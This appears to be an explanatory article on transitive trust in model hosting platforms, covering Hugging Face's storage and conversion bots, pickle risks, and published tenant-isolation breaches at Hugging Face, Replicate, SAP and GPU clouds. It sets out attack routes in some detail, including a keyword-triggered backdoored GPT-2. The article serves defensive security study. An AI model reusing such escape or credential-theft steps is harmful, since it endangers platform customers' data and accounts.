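# Transitive trust in model hosting platforms: shared infrastructure, build pipelines, conversion bots and access controls

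## How model hosting platforms work and what users trust when they download

A model hosting platform is an online service where people publish machine-learning models for others to download or run. The main part of a model is its weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. A small configuration file describes the network. Replicate mainly runs models on its own machines and sends customers the output, while Hugging Face's public site, the Hub, mainly stores model files for users to download. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the Hub holds over 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 2 million small applications. These rounded figures are consistent with a steep rise from 2025, for which Hugging Face (2026) reported just over 2 million public models, a little more than half a million public datasets and 13 million registered users.

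Users can download a model from the Hugging Face Hub with one line of code, but the download relies on storage services, scanners, automated accounts and build systems. Many of these can change what the user receives if they have a fault. Hugging Face is the natural example because it publicly documents much of this infrastructure, including its storage protocol.

### What a platform does besides storing files

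The Hub stores everything that has a version history in Git repositories. Git is the version-control system that most programmers use for source code. It keeps every past state of a folder and identifies each saved change, or commit, by a hash, a long string computed from the contents. A revision is one exact version of a repository. A user who requests a model by name alone gets the current files on the repository's main branch, which the owner can change at any time. Adding a commit hash to the request returns the same files every time.

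Anyone can propose a change to a public repository by opening a pull request, unless the owner has turned the feature off. On the code host GitHub, outside contributors usually work in a separate copy of the repository. On Hugging Face, according to its *Pull requests and Discussions*, the proposed files instead go directly into the source repository, under a special reference that ordinary downloads skip but anyone can fetch. A stranger's files can therefore be in a well-known model's repository, at an address that starts with the well-known name, before the owner has looked at them.

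The Hub also runs models, a service called hosted inference. Visitors can try a model on its page, programmers can send requests to hosted models, and customers can rent machines that serve one model for them alone. Users send input and receive output but never receive the weights, so they rely on the platform to run the right model and keep their input private.

A Space is an application that a user hosts on the Hub, typically a web page that demonstrates a model. Its code is stored in a Git repository, and the platform rebuilds and restarts the application after each new commit, according to Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview*. Many Spaces need secrets, such as passwords, keys or tokens for other services. In most Spaces, the platform supplies these as environment variables, which are named values that a program can read while it runs. Owners on paid plans can make a Space "protected", which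 lets the public use the application but hides its source code.

Hugging Face creates some of the files on the Hub itself. To preview datasets as tables, it converts the first 5 GB of every dataset into Parquet, a format for large tables, unless the dataset is already in that format. An automated account then opens a discussion in the repository to announce the result, according to Hugging Face's *Data Studio*. Anyone who queries these Parquet files is reading a copy that Hugging Face made. A similar account, a conversion bot, converts models to a safer file format and proposes the new file in a pull request.

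Most users access the platform through a client library, a package installed on their own computer. The usual one for models is Transformers, a Python library that Hugging Face maintains. Its function `from_pretrained` downloads the weights and the configuration and builds the network from them. Some models need Python code that Transformers lacks. To load these, the user must set the option `trust_remote_code`, which allows code from the repository to run on the user's machine. Hugging Face's *Loading models* recommends specifying a commit hash in that case, because the code in the repository may have changed since the user last read it.

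Platforms authenticate accounts with access tokens. A token is a string that lets whoever holds it act as an account, within the token's permissions. Programs can hold tokens too, which is how a bot can open a pull request.

### Containers, clusters and registries

Hosted inference, Spaces and conversion all run programs for many people on one fleet of machines. Platforms generally do this with containers. A container is a packaged program that runs apart from others but usually shares the host's operating-system kernel, the core software that controls memory, disks and network. Sharing the kernel lets containers start fast and waste little memory, but a flaw in the kernel can expose every container on the machine.

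A container starts from a package called an image, which machines fetch from a store called a container registry. Hugging Face runs its own registry. Its rented inference machines can also use images from Docker Hub or from the registries of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Hugging Face's *Deploy with your own container*; the service then builds a new image from the customer's image and the model's files. Anyone who can write to a registry can influence what machines run the next time they fetch from it.

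Kubernetes, a widely used system for running large numbers of containers, groups machines, called nodes, into a cluster. Each node runs containers in units called pods, which hold one or more containers. *Xet is on the Hub* (2025) describes a load problem at Hugging Face in February 2025, after the company moved the first repositories to a new storage system. One pod had hundreds of active uploads while others had fewer than ten, and adding nodes made little difference at first. The busy pod was holding uploads in memory faster than it could write them to disk, so each upload slowed while new ones kept arriving. Engineers fixed the problem by capping the number of uploads each machine accepts. This wasn't a security problem, but it shows a typical arrangement in which hundreds of people's files pass through the memory and disk of a single pod.

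### Pickle and safetensors

For years PyTorch, a library many researchers use to train neural networks, saved weights as pickle files. Pickle is a general Python format, and a pickle file consists of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the saved object. These instructions can import a function and call it with arguments from the file. An ordinary model file uses them to rebuild its arrays, but a hostile file can use them to call a function that executes any text as code. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* includes a harmless demonstration, a file that prints a taunt when somebody loads it and then returns exactly the data the user expected. A real attack could likewise leave the victim with a working model and no reason to suspect anything.

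The Hub's scanner reads the list of functions that a pickle imports, without running the file, and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face describes the method as "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final check to the user. PyTorch has since restricted its loading function, which from version 2.6 accepts only weights and related data by default, as PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* announced. The risk is now mostly in older installations and in programs that switch the restriction off.

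The safetensors format has no mechanism for running code. A file consists of a header of at most 100 MB, which describes each array of numbers, followed by the raw numbers. Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI paid the security firm Trail of Bits to examine the library for reading and writing these files. The auditors found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. They did find that missing checks allowed polyglot files, which are valid in two formats at once, and the developers added the checks.

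Safetensors is now the default format on the Hub. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the format's code repository, trademark and governance passed to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects. Hugging Face's two core maintainers still lead the day-to-day work, so users of the format rely on both organisations.

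The safetensors guarantee covers only code inside the weights file. It doesn't cover Python code elsewhere in the repository or the values of the weights. If somebody alters the weights so that a model gives bad answers on certain inputs, the result is still a valid safetensors file.

### One upload, from the author's machine to a stranger's

After an author trains a model and saves it as safetensors, the first systems to handle the file are the author's computer, its disk and the Python packages installed on it.

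The upload client then cuts the file into chunks of about 64 KB, drops duplicates and packs the rest into blocks of about 64 MB. Hugging Face accepted this extra complexity to avoid uploading the whole file each time. Its storage team, for example, keeps a 5 GB database and typically adds 1 MB at a time. Git LFS, the older storage system, had to upload all 5 GB at each update, which took about 13 minutes at the team's example speed. Xet, the newer system, uploads only the new part, which takes a tenth of a second.

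To upload a file, the client presents the author's access token to the Hub. If the token carries write permission for that repository, the Hub issues a second, short-lived token for the storage service, as Hugging Face's *Xet documentation* specifies. The client then sends the file in blocks to a content-addressed store, which files each block under a hash of its contents. A pod in the store writes the upload to a temporary file, validates it and passes it to Amazon S3, where the data stays. The Git repository gets only a small pointer file in place of the large one, as Hugging Face's *Xet* describes. Files from older clients go to Git LFS storage first, and a background process later moves them to the content-addressed store, according to Hugging Face's *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet*.

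Each commit also triggers the Hub's malware scanner, which can take a few minutes. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* notes that a file with no badge may still be queued, or its scan may have failed. The absence of a warning is therefore weak evidence that a file is safe, especially if the file is only minutes old.

When another user calls `from_pretrained` with the model's name, the Hub looks up the name and revision and finds the pointer. The client then queries the store, which returns an ordered list of the chunks needed to rebuild the file, along with signed, short-lived links that give access only to certain ranges of data. The client downloads those ranges through a content delivery network, a set of servers that deliver data for the store. Hugging Face's *Download Protocol* requires the client to check that each piece has the expected length before joining the pieces in order. The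 safetensors library then reads the file, and Transformers builds the network.

The same operator supplies both the chunks and the list of them. If the list described a different file, the client would rebuild that file without reporting an error.

### Transitive trust and the trusted set

A user who downloads a model chooses the model and perhaps its author, but does not choose the storage pods or the delivery network. Transitive trust means relying on a party you did not choose because something you rely on depends on it.

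A diagram makes the idea exact. Let every person, account, program and machine involved be a point, and draw an arrow from A to B when A can alter what B delivers or read what B holds. The user's trusted set is every point from which the user can be reached by following arrows. For a user u, in symbols:

T(u) = { v : there is a path v → … → u }

Trust can extend through many steps. When a registry supplies the image that a converter starts from, and the converter writes the model file that a user loads, the user is trusting the registry too, even if they don't know what a registry is.

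A set drawn this way can include parties that could do no damage. Suppose A can read B's files and B can alter what C delivers. A can act as B and so reach C if those files include B's access token, but A learns nothing useful if they are public logs. In both cases, the diagram includes A in the set for anyone who relies on C. The diagram therefore gives an upper limit on who could do damage, and making a platform safer largely means removing arrows from it.

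Trust here means reliance, while trustworthiness is how likely a party is to behave well and keep intruders out. A user may rely on a careless stranger or a very well-run storage company, and both count as trusted. People easily confuse trust with trustworthiness when they see a signature. An author on the Hugging Face Hub can sign commits with a cryptographic key, but Hugging Face notes that a signature guarantees where a file came from, not that the file is safe. The signature identifies whom the user is relying on, and the user needs other evidence to judge whether that person is trustworthy.

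The diagram also separates two problems that news reports tend to merge: malicious files and compromised platforms. In the first case, someone uploads a harmful model, and the platform stores and delivers it as designed. Scanners, safer file formats and care in choosing authors help against this. In the second, an intruder somewhere along the path changes files or reads private data, even though the author may be honest and the upload clean. Choosing a reputable author doesn't help here, and the intruder may also control the platform's scanner. A malicious file threatens those who load it, while an intruder in a shared system may reach users of thousands of repositories. Hugging Face suffered an intrusion in July 2026. A malicious file can also lead to a compromised platform, because platforms load strangers' files on their own machines whenever they run or convert a model.

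### Who is in the set when a bot made the file

When a user wants a model in safetensors but its author uploaded only a pickle, the Transformers library can get a converted copy automatically. According to Hugging Face's *Make using safetensors files automated*, the note on the change that introduced this feature, the library looks for an open pull request that already contains a safetensors copy and uses that. If there is none, it sends a request to the conversion service, waits, and loads the file from the new pull request.

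A model can be converted, and the new file used, without its owner's agreement. A typical message from Hugging Face's conversion bot, *Adding `safetensors` variant of this model*, describes the new file as equivalent to the original and tells the owner to feel free to ignore the request to merge it. It also says that the demonstration box on the model's page will run on the new file even if the owner never merges it. The owner merged it in this case. People other than the owner can also request a conversion, since HiddenLayer, a security company that probed the service for weaknesses, was able to submit other people's repositories.

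The user's trusted set then looks roughly like this:

| Member | What it could do | Did the user choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's author | Set the original weights | Yes |
| Other accounts with write access to the repository | Replace files, merge pull requests | No |
| The bot's account and whoever holds its token | Propose files under a familiar name | No |
| The converter's code and its contributors | Decide what goes into the new file | No |
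| The packages that the converter installs | Alter the new file from inside the converter | No |
| The machines and container image behind the converter | Read the bot's token, alter the file in memory | No |
| The Hub's login, routing and Git servers | Decide which file a name and revision lead to | Yes, by using the Hub |
| The content-addressed store and Amazon S3 | Withhold or replace stored data | No |
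| The content delivery network | Alter or observe data on its way | No |
| The client libraries on the user's computer | Load any file, with the user's own permissions | In part |

Several rows in the table cover more than one party. The converter is a Space, and its file listing on Hugging Face showed 77 commits by seven contributors and a list of the outside packages it needs. The last row covers Transformers, the safetensors library, PyTorch and their dependencies. The user chose an author, a platform and one or two libraries, and in doing so also trusted the other parties.

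A converted copy can also go wrong without an attacker. If the author later corrects the original weights, the bot's copy may stay the same, and anyone who prefers safetensors gets the old model. When a user raised this in a discussion on Hugging Face, a maintainer replied that with several model files in a repository there is "no clear way to know who's what or where things come from". The user suggested storing the hash of the original inside the converted file. The hash would show which version the bot had converted, but anyone downloading the file would still have to trust the converter to have preserved the weights.

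### Ten parties at one per cent

Suppose now that the ten rows are ten independent parties, and that each has a 1% chance of compromise in a given year. One party gets through the year safely with probability 0.99, and all ten do with probability 0.99^10, about 0.904. The chance that at least one of them falls is therefore

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096, or about 9.6%.

The 1% is an assumption for illustration, and the real probability would differ widely between, for example, a hobbyist's account and Amazon's storage service. The result is the chance that at least one party is compromised, which is higher than the chance that this particular user is harmed, since an intruder may be after something else. The calculation is more useful for showing how risk grows than for estimating the total. With n parties and a small probability p for each, the total is close to n × p, so each additional party adds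 nearly all of its own risk.

Independence is the least realistic assumption, because several rows of the table are services that Hugging Face runs, and services under one operator can share machines and credentials. If a single administrator's credential gave access to all ten parties and had a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one compromise would rise only slightly, from 9.6% to 1 − 0.99^11, or about 10.5%. The chance that all ten are compromised in the same year would rise from 0.01^10, or one in a hundred billion billion, to about 1%.

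That second number matters because some members of the set check others. A scanner can catch a bad file in the store, and a commit history can show that someone swapped a file. An intruder with a credential for all of these can change both the file and the record that would have revealed the change.

Shared storage links otherwise unrelated parties. According to a page on deduplication in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the store compares some of a new file's chunks with everything it already holds, across all repositories, and keeps only one copy of each block. A single stored block can therefore serve many unrelated models. The store files blocks under their own hashes, so a client that recomputes a hash can detect a changed block, provided that the list of hashes it received is genuine. Shared machines also link unrelated customers. If two customers' containers run on one node, they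 usually depend on the same kernel, and a flaw in that kernel can bring down both.

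## Tenant isolation: running strangers' models on shared machines

A platform that runs many customers' models on shared machines has to stop each customer, or tenant, from reading or changing another tenant's models, data or results, even when one of them is hostile. This is called tenant isolation, and engineers call a breach of it cross-tenant access. With good isolation, a user doesn't have to trust the other tenants on the same machine. If isolation fails, the user has to trust all of them, and on most platforms anybody with an account can become one.

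### Five layers of isolation

Platforms combine several layers, because each one leaves something shared.

| Layer | What it separates | What tenants may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The memory of running programs | Files, network and kernel |
| Container | A program's view of files, other programs and the network | The host's kernel |
| Virtual machine | Whole operating systems, each with its own kernel | The host's kernel, the hypervisor and the hardware |
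| Network | The machines and services that a program can contact | Any service that all tenants are free to contact |
| Cloud identity | The cloud resources that a program's credentials open | Any identity that belongs to the machine and not to the tenant |

Containers rely on namespaces, a Linux kernel feature that gives a group of programs its own view of one kind of resource. A process namespace hides programs outside the group, and a network namespace gives the group its own addresses and connections. Operators can set these separately, so two containers can share a network without seeing each other's programs.

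A hypervisor is a program that divides a physical computer, the host, into several simulated ones, called virtual machines or guests. Each guest runs its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over one guest's kernel still has to get through the hypervisor or the host's kernel to reach another guest.

Cloud identity is easier to overlook. Machines in a cloud need credentials, for example to fetch container images, and they get temporary ones from the instance metadata service, at an address reachable from inside the machine. Normally any program that can reach this address can get the credentials too, so a platform that runs strangers' programs has to block their access to it.

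### Why inference services run their customers' code

A platform that loads pickle models runs whatever code their uploaders put in them. Other services accept code openly. Replicate's customers upload a container that holds the model, its libraries and a small web server. Customers of SAP AI Core, SAP's service for training and running models, supply the training procedure. A platform could avoid running customers' code by accepting only safetensors files for network designs that its own software already supports, but it would then have to turn away unusual designs, custom processing steps and all training code.

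When the cloud security company Wiz studied Hugging Face in 2024, the platform still ran pickle models on its own machines after its scanner had flagged them as dangerous, because many users depended on the format. A warning helps users decide whether to download a file, but it doesn't limit what the file's code can reach once the platform loads it. The platform therefore has to assume that the code is hostile and confine it.

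### Wiz's route through Hugging Face's inference service

Wiz's researchers tested whether the service confined such code well enough. They copied GPT-2, a small language model, along with the configuration that told Hugging Face how to run it. They altered the weights file so that loading it would give them a remote command line, then uploaded the result as a private model. When they sent it a request through the Inference API, the service behind the demonstration boxes on model pages, the code ran. For convenience, they then built a version that answered ordinary questions normally and carried out commands when a question contained a chosen keyword.

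The researchers were in a pod on a Kubernetes cluster that Hugging Face rented from Amazon. From inside the pod they could reach the node's metadata service, which gave them the node's cloud credentials. Amazon lets a node exchange these for a Kubernetes token if the request includes the right cluster name. The researchers tried a few guesses, which failed, but the node's credentials also let them list machines, and a label on those machines included the cluster's name. With the token, they could act as a node.

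In that role they listed all the pods in the cluster, looked up their own and read the secrets associated with it. They argued that such secrets would let an attacker move further through the cluster.

Wiz concluded that it could have reached other customers' models. The published steps end with obtaining the secrets, and the researchers don't describe opening another customer's model, so cross-tenant access was strongly inferred but not demonstrated. They also call the attack a container escape, although none of the published steps uses a kernel flaw. The separation of cloud identity failed because the pod could obtain credentials meant for the machine it ran on.

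Hugging Face had left the metadata service accessible, which Wiz describes as a common misconfiguration or insecure default in Amazon's Kubernetes service. Wiz had already used the same trick as a puzzle in a public training game. The permission to list machines was also a default. Wiz found running Spaces quite restrictive and well isolated, and got further there only through the build stage, which had write access to a shared container registry.

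### Keeping pods away from the metadata service

The researchers recommended version 2 of Amazon's metadata service with a hop limit. In version 2, a program must first request a session token. The operator can set the hop limit on the reply, which is a counter that each router lowers by one. A router discards the reply when the counter runs out. With a limit of one, the reply reaches programs that run directly on the node. A pod normally has its own virtual network, one hop further away, so it never receives the token.

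The remedy relies on that extra hop. The limit doesn't stop a pod that uses the node's own network, because that pod is no further away than the node's other programs. The limit also doesn't reduce what an intruder who reaches the node by another route can do with its credentials. An operator can reduce this second risk by removing permissions that the node doesn't need. Node credentials mattered again in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

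### Hugging Face's middle course on pickle

Hugging Face replied that it had resolved all the issues related to the exploit. It also listed three options for pickle: ban the format, do nothing, or keep allowing it while reducing the risk. The company chose the third "for now", saying that the community still used pickle often, in many cases for tests or other low-risk work where people preferred a familiar format. It described this choice as a burden on its engineering and security teams.

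Most of the measures Hugging Face listed help people who download models. It had documented the risk, built scanners, put warnings on models and promoted safetensors. Only one concerns tenant isolation. The company wrote that it had heavily segmented and strengthened the areas where models run, but it didn't specify how, so an outsider can't tell from the reply which layers now separate one customer's model from another's.

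Banning pickle would have protected more downloaders, but the platform would have lost every model that had been published only as a pickle and since abandoned by its author. A ban would also have done less for isolation than it might seem, because Spaces run their owners' programs anyway and customers can bring their own containers to the rented inference machines. The platform would still have needed to confine hostile code. Ignoring pickle would have taken the least effort but been the hardest choice to defend. The middle course is reasonable if the confinement works, but the researchers had just shown that it was faulty.

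Hugging Face didn't rule out dropping pickle later, and passed on a warning from Nicolas Patry, the creator of safetensors, that pickle might lose support in the near future. It complained that other open-source projects and large technology firms had contributed little to a solution. PyTorch later restricted its loading function by default, which partly answers that complaint. Hugging Face and Wiz's praise for each other deserves some skepticism, since Hugging Face had recently adopted Wiz's security products.

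### Replicate: one network for the model and its supervisor

At Replicate, container isolation and cloud identity controls worked, but network isolation failed. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, the researchers uploaded their own container and ran commands in it as root, the Linux administrator account. Their pod had no special privileges on its node, so they could not easily break out, and it had no Kubernetes credentials, so they could not issue commands to the cluster.

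They then noticed an open network connection that belonged to a program they couldn't see. The program was running in another container in the same pod. Kubernetes gives all containers in a pod the same network, which development teams often don't realise. The connection carried unencrypted traffic to Redis, an in-memory data store that Replicate used as a queue for customers' requests and results. Redis required a password for new connections. The researchers didn't have it, but they controlled enough of the shared network to insert their own commands into the existing connection.

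Each request in the queue contained the customer's input, details of the model and the customer, and an address to notify when the result was ready. The researchers took a request from a second account they owned, changed the notification address to a server they controlled, and put the request back. Their server received the input and then the output, and they proved that it could also alter the output. Wiz concluded that an attacker could have read the prompts and results of every Replicate customer, but reported no compromise of customer data. This test went further than the one at Hugging Face because the researchers crossed from one account into another, though they owned both.

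Replicate published its own account in *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, by nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke. The company had relied on containers, limits on what a model could contact, and a supervising program called director. Director held the credentials and communicated with the rest of Replicate so the model didn't have to. The attack worked because a model had raw access to the network it shared with director and director's traffic was also unencrypted.

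Replicate's engineers already knew they should encrypt the traffic, but had put it off because they thought network isolation gave them more time. They had missed that the two containers shared a network. Layered defence is weaker than it tends to look in diagrams, because a team that trusts one layer will postpone work on another.

On 2 February 2024, Replicate removed two Linux capabilities from all model containers. Linux divides the administrator's authority into separate powers called capabilities, and these two had given models privileged access to the network. Replicate made the change less than a day after the researchers suggested it and just over two weeks after their first report. It has also encrypted all internal traffic from model pods since 20 February. nickstenning and colleagues found no evidence that anybody had exploited the weakness.

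### SAP AI Core: a trusted internal network

SAP lets customers run their own code, so the researchers didn't need a malicious model file to begin. All of a pod's traffic had to pass through a proxy, which kept them off the internal network. According to Wiz's *SAPwned*, SAP's automatic checks rejected pods that asked to run as root but allowed any other user ID, including the proxy's. The traffic rules exempted the proxy, so when the researchers ran their program under the proxy's user ID, it was exempt too.

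Several services on the internal network required no password. Six file stores held training data and code in folders labelled by customer number. A log server exposed the credentials for its own storage. An outdated part of Helm, a tool that installs software on Kubernetes, accepted a package from the researchers and gave them a pod with full administrator rights over the cluster.

With those rights, they could have entered other customers' pods and altered those customers' models. They could also read credentials that customers had entrusted to SAP. The credentials for their own account included keys to Amazon storage and Docker Hub. An isolation failure at SAP could therefore have exposed customers' accounts at other companies.

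Wiz again reported no compromise of customer data, although its researchers had listed the file stores and seen other customers' folders. The phrase seems to mean that nobody took or misused the data. The researchers reported the flaws on 25 January 2024, and SAP issued a first fix on 16 February. Twelve days later they had got around it using two new flaws. SAP had fixed everything by 15 May.

The network layer failed first, but most of the damage happened because the internal services behind it didn't require passwords. The researchers judged that properly protecting those services could have made this a minor incident instead of a complete takeover.

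### Black Hat 2025: escaping through the graphics toolkit

At the Black Hat security conference in 2025, Ben-Sasson and Riancho presented an attack that, unlike the attacks above, broke the container's isolation. They tried it on two platforms.

The weakness was in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors, or GPUs. AI services can hardly avoid this software because large models run on GPUs, mostly NVIDIA's. When a container started, the toolkit checked a list of file locations for safety and then connected them one by one. An attacker could prepare an image in which the first connection changed where the second location led. The toolkit had already approved the second location, so it didn't check again and connected the host's whole file system into the container.

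On Replicate, Ben-Sasson and Riancho searched the host and found the password for the central Redis queue. Anyone with that password could read and interfere with prompts and results from both public and private models. Encrypting traffic does not stop an intruder who has the password, and one queue still served many customers.

On Paperspace, DigitalOcean's GPU service, the researchers found powerful Kubernetes credentials on the node. They used them to count the cluster's 727 nodes and look up a registry credential for Riancho's test container. An attacker with the same access could have obtained customers' models, source code and secrets. In both cases, the researchers described a route to customer data but showed none of it. NVIDIA, Replicate and DigitalOcean worked with them on fixes, and NVIDIA patched the toolkit in version 1.16.2.

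A second escape through the same toolkit became public in July 2025. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, a helper program that ran with full privileges on the host accepted settings from the customer's image, which let a hostile container gain root there. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. The risk was greatest on services that let customers run their own containers on shared GPUs, as model hosting platforms do.

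### Are containers enough?

Containers are fast, cheap and familiar, and many operators use them as the only barrier between customers. The claim that this barrier is enough depends on four premises.

**Container isolation depends on the shared kernel having no flaw that a container can use.** For this reason, ITOps Times puts all the containers on a host in one "failure domain". In spring 2026, researchers disclosed such a flaw, called Copy Fail. The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), warned its staff that a compromised container could escape to the host and that tenants on shared infrastructure were at risk. It added that the disk might show no tampering afterwards, because the attack alters only copies of files in memory. According to UCLA, the flaw came from a 2017 optimisation, so it had been in the kernel for about nine years. In *Copy Fail*, Im (2026) demonstrated the whole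 route from an ordinary Kubernetes pod to root on the host.

**Isolation depends on privileged programs on the host handling the container's contents safely.** Both NVIDIA flaws violated this condition, and a perfectly secure kernel would not have stopped them. Platforms that run large models usually need the toolkit, unlike those that run ordinary websites.

**Keeping tenants apart depends on the systems around the container as well as on the container itself.** At Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP, those systems failed to keep tenants apart. The problem extends beyond those companies. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports tests of 32 clusters from 25 companies that rent out GPUs. One company had given each tenant a separate Kubernetes control plane, the part that manages a cluster, but ran the tenants' containers on the same nodes. The software there was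 more than two years old, and the program that manages each node was reachable from the internet. The testers ran code in a second tenant that they also owned.

The company had built this with open-source software from vCluster, which advises against shared nodes for such customers in its documentation. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) blames the provider's configuration. vCluster has an interest in that conclusion, but its technical point is sound, since a separate control plane does not isolate programs that run on the same kernel.

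Another tenant on that cluster was a well-known inference provider with public customers, who probably didn't know which company it rented from. Any tenant of that company could have used what Nanos and colleagues call a trivial exploit to read those customers' prompts and perhaps change the answers. If a customer's coding assistant acts on answers without asking, an altered answer can make it run commands on the customer's computer.

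**Operators install fixes before attackers use the flaws.** In 2026 the same testers found that the NVIDIA escape from July 2025 still worked at multiple providers. On 6 December 2026, NHN Cloud, a large South Korean provider, announced that attackers had used flaws in NVIDIA's GPU drivers to breach containers and install malware. According to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026), the company found traces of outside communication from customer machines on a compromised hypervisor. It had not confirmed any theft of personal data. It also had not named the flaws, so nobody outside the company can yet tell whether a patch was available in time.

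Some of the evidence favours containers. In the first study of Replicate the container held, and researchers found nearly all of these weaknesses before any known criminal did. The tests by Nanos and colleagues don't give an industry-wide failure rate, because they cover providers that agreed to lend a cluster for a public rating. Containers may well be enough between departments of one company, where nobody expects a colleague to upload an attack. But a public model platform accepts uploads from anyone, and there each of the four premises has failed at least once since 2024.

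### What a virtual machine adds

Ben-Sasson and Riancho advised against using containers as the only barrier. They recommended virtual machines or gVisor, a sandbox that puts an extra layer of software between a container and the host's kernel. In the 2026 tests, where a provider had put each container inside a virtual machine, the old NVIDIA escape gave the testers root on the virtual machine but not on the physical host. The virtual machine limited the damage, but the testers didn't try to get any further, so the tests don't show how strong a barrier it was.

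Vercel, which hosts web applications, tested a barrier of this kind in public. Its Sandbox service runs each customer's code in a container inside a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. A firewall on the host controls what the microVM can contact. For two weeks from 18 August 2026, Vercel offered up to $50,000 for each flaw, from a pool of $1 million (Firerun, *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds*, 2026).

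The challenge produced one critical-severity finding, which Yibelo's *PwnEscape* traces to the Linux networking code on the host. The hypervisor was not at fault, and Yibelo found no mistake in Vercel's set-up. His team got its first result within three days, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as its main reasoning engine.

*Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that each packet the researcher sent from a guest on Vercel's live service could return about 32 bytes of the host's memory. At that rate, reading a gigabyte takes about 31 million packets, but a password may fit into one. The researcher crashed and took over hosts only on his own machines. According to Vercel, none of the challenge's entrants demonstrated access to customers' files, secrets or application data. *Firecracker VM Escape* describes how Yibelo used the flaw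 in November to gain root on a test host running Firecracker, the microVM software that Vercel uses.

Virtual machines can therefore fail too. They still help, because an attacker who starts inside a container needs a way through two barriers. Suppose that in a given year an attacker has a working container escape with probability 5%, and a working escape from a virtual machine with probability 1%. If the two are independent, the attacker has both with probability

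0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 0.05%,

which is a hundredth of the risk with containers alone. Both percentages are assumptions, and so is independence. Guests and hosts often run the same Linux code, so one discovery may weaken both barriers, and the real gain is probably smaller.

Other leaks bypass the barrier. In September 2026, Cloudflare (2026), which runs a large network of servers, disclosed one in its container service. Each container got disk space in 64 KB blocks from a pool that all customers shared, and Cloudflare had turned off the setting that wiped blocks between customers. A researcher could write 4 KB to a newly allocated block and read whatever the previous customer had left in the other 60 KB.

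This worked in 18 of 24 attempts, and on 20 of 22 machines across four continents, according to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Fixes Flaw That Let One Container Read Another Customer's Leftover Disk* (2026). An attacker couldn't choose a victim, but the leftover data included databases, browser profiles and files of credentials. The researchers did obtain other customers' data, but they reported that their scripts output only counts and format checks, not contents, and they later deleted the material. Cloudflare switched the wiping back on, then retired every running disk and cleared stored image layers that might hold old data. In the records it had kept, it found no sign that anybody else had used the method, but it didn't say how far back those records went.

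Isolation can also fail inside the program that runs the model. A language model avoids repeating work by storing intermediate results for text it has processed in a KV cache. A mismatched setting for the model GLM-5.3 triggered a bug in SGLang, an open-source inference server, and exposed parts of this cache across requests, according to Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026). This kind of fault can occur without a hostile model or a sandbox escape. Running different models in separate virtual machines doesn't isolate users' requests from each other when they share one copy of a model.

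### The cost of stronger separation

Not every platform puts each tenant in its own virtual machine, and Edera's *A Critical NVIDIA AI Vulnerability and The Principle of Isolation* blames cost. Edera argues that large clouds separate their direct customers from each other, but a company that rents from such a cloud often doesn't pay to separate its own customers. Edera sells isolation software and gains from this diagnosis, but it does fit Hugging Face's case, where many people's models ran inside one Hugging Face cluster on Amazon's cloud.

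Sharing is tempting because it requires far fewer GPUs. Suppose 100 customers each keep one GPU busy 5% of the time. Their combined work would fill five GPUs, so a shared pool that runs at half capacity, to absorb busy periods, needs ten. Giving each customer a dedicated GPU would take 100, each idle 95% of the time.

Virtual machines fall between the two. The platform can start one from the shared pool when a request arrives and discard it afterwards, so it doesn't need 100 GPUs. Each guest needs extra memory for its own kernel, and the model can't answer until the platform has started the guest and loaded the weights. A guest also usually takes a whole GPU or a fixed slice of one, which makes it harder to fit many small models onto one chip. This overhead may not be worthwhile for a free demonstration that somebody tries twice a month, but it is easier to justify for a company's private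 model.

A customer on dedicated hardware still shares a network with other customers and may get a machine that others have used before. On one cluster, Nanos and colleagues could see 532 names and endpoints, some of them other customers', because the provider had misconfigured the keys of its high-speed internal network. They also warn about BlueField cards, network cards with their own processor, memory and operating system. Providers use these cards to keep customers' traffic apart, but in the default mode, anyone with root on the server can access the card and install new software on it. A customer who rents a whole server usually has root.

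Reinstalling the server doesn't erase the card, so one customer's tampering could remain for the next customer. The testers checked only a handful of providers and found at least one server that let the customer access the card. A provider can prevent this by switching the cards to a stricter mode and reinstalling the cards' software between customers.

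## Build pipelines and shared container registries

Tenant isolation protects programs while they run. The platform has to build them first, and the build machines usually have credentials that a customer's program should never have. If an intruder alters a program during the build, the platform will isolate and run the altered version just as it would the original.

### From a commit to a running application

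A CI/CD pipeline (the letters stand for continuous integration and continuous delivery) builds, tests and releases software automatically whenever its source changes. For a Space, a typical pipeline works like this:

1. The owner saves a commit, which triggers a build.
2. The platform assigns a build machine and copies the source code to it.
3. The build machine downloads the outside packages, or dependencies, that the application needs.
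4. It packs the code and the dependencies into a container image.
5. It uploads, or pushes, the image to a container registry.
6. Another machine downloads, or pulls, the image and starts a container from it. This step is deployment.

The pipeline for a library such as PyTorch has similar steps but ends by publishing a package. Most Python packages go to the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public store from which Python's installer downloads them.

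Many open-source projects build their software with GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. A workflow file lists the events that start a job and the steps in it. The job can use actions, which are ready-made components from other people's repositories. A project that uses an action relies on whoever wrote that action and any other actions inside it.

### Code that runs during the build

The owner of a Space can supply a Dockerfile, a list of instructions for building the image. The RUN instruction executes a command on the build machine, and CMD sets the command that the container executes when it starts. Both can run any code the owner chooses, but in different places and with different rights.

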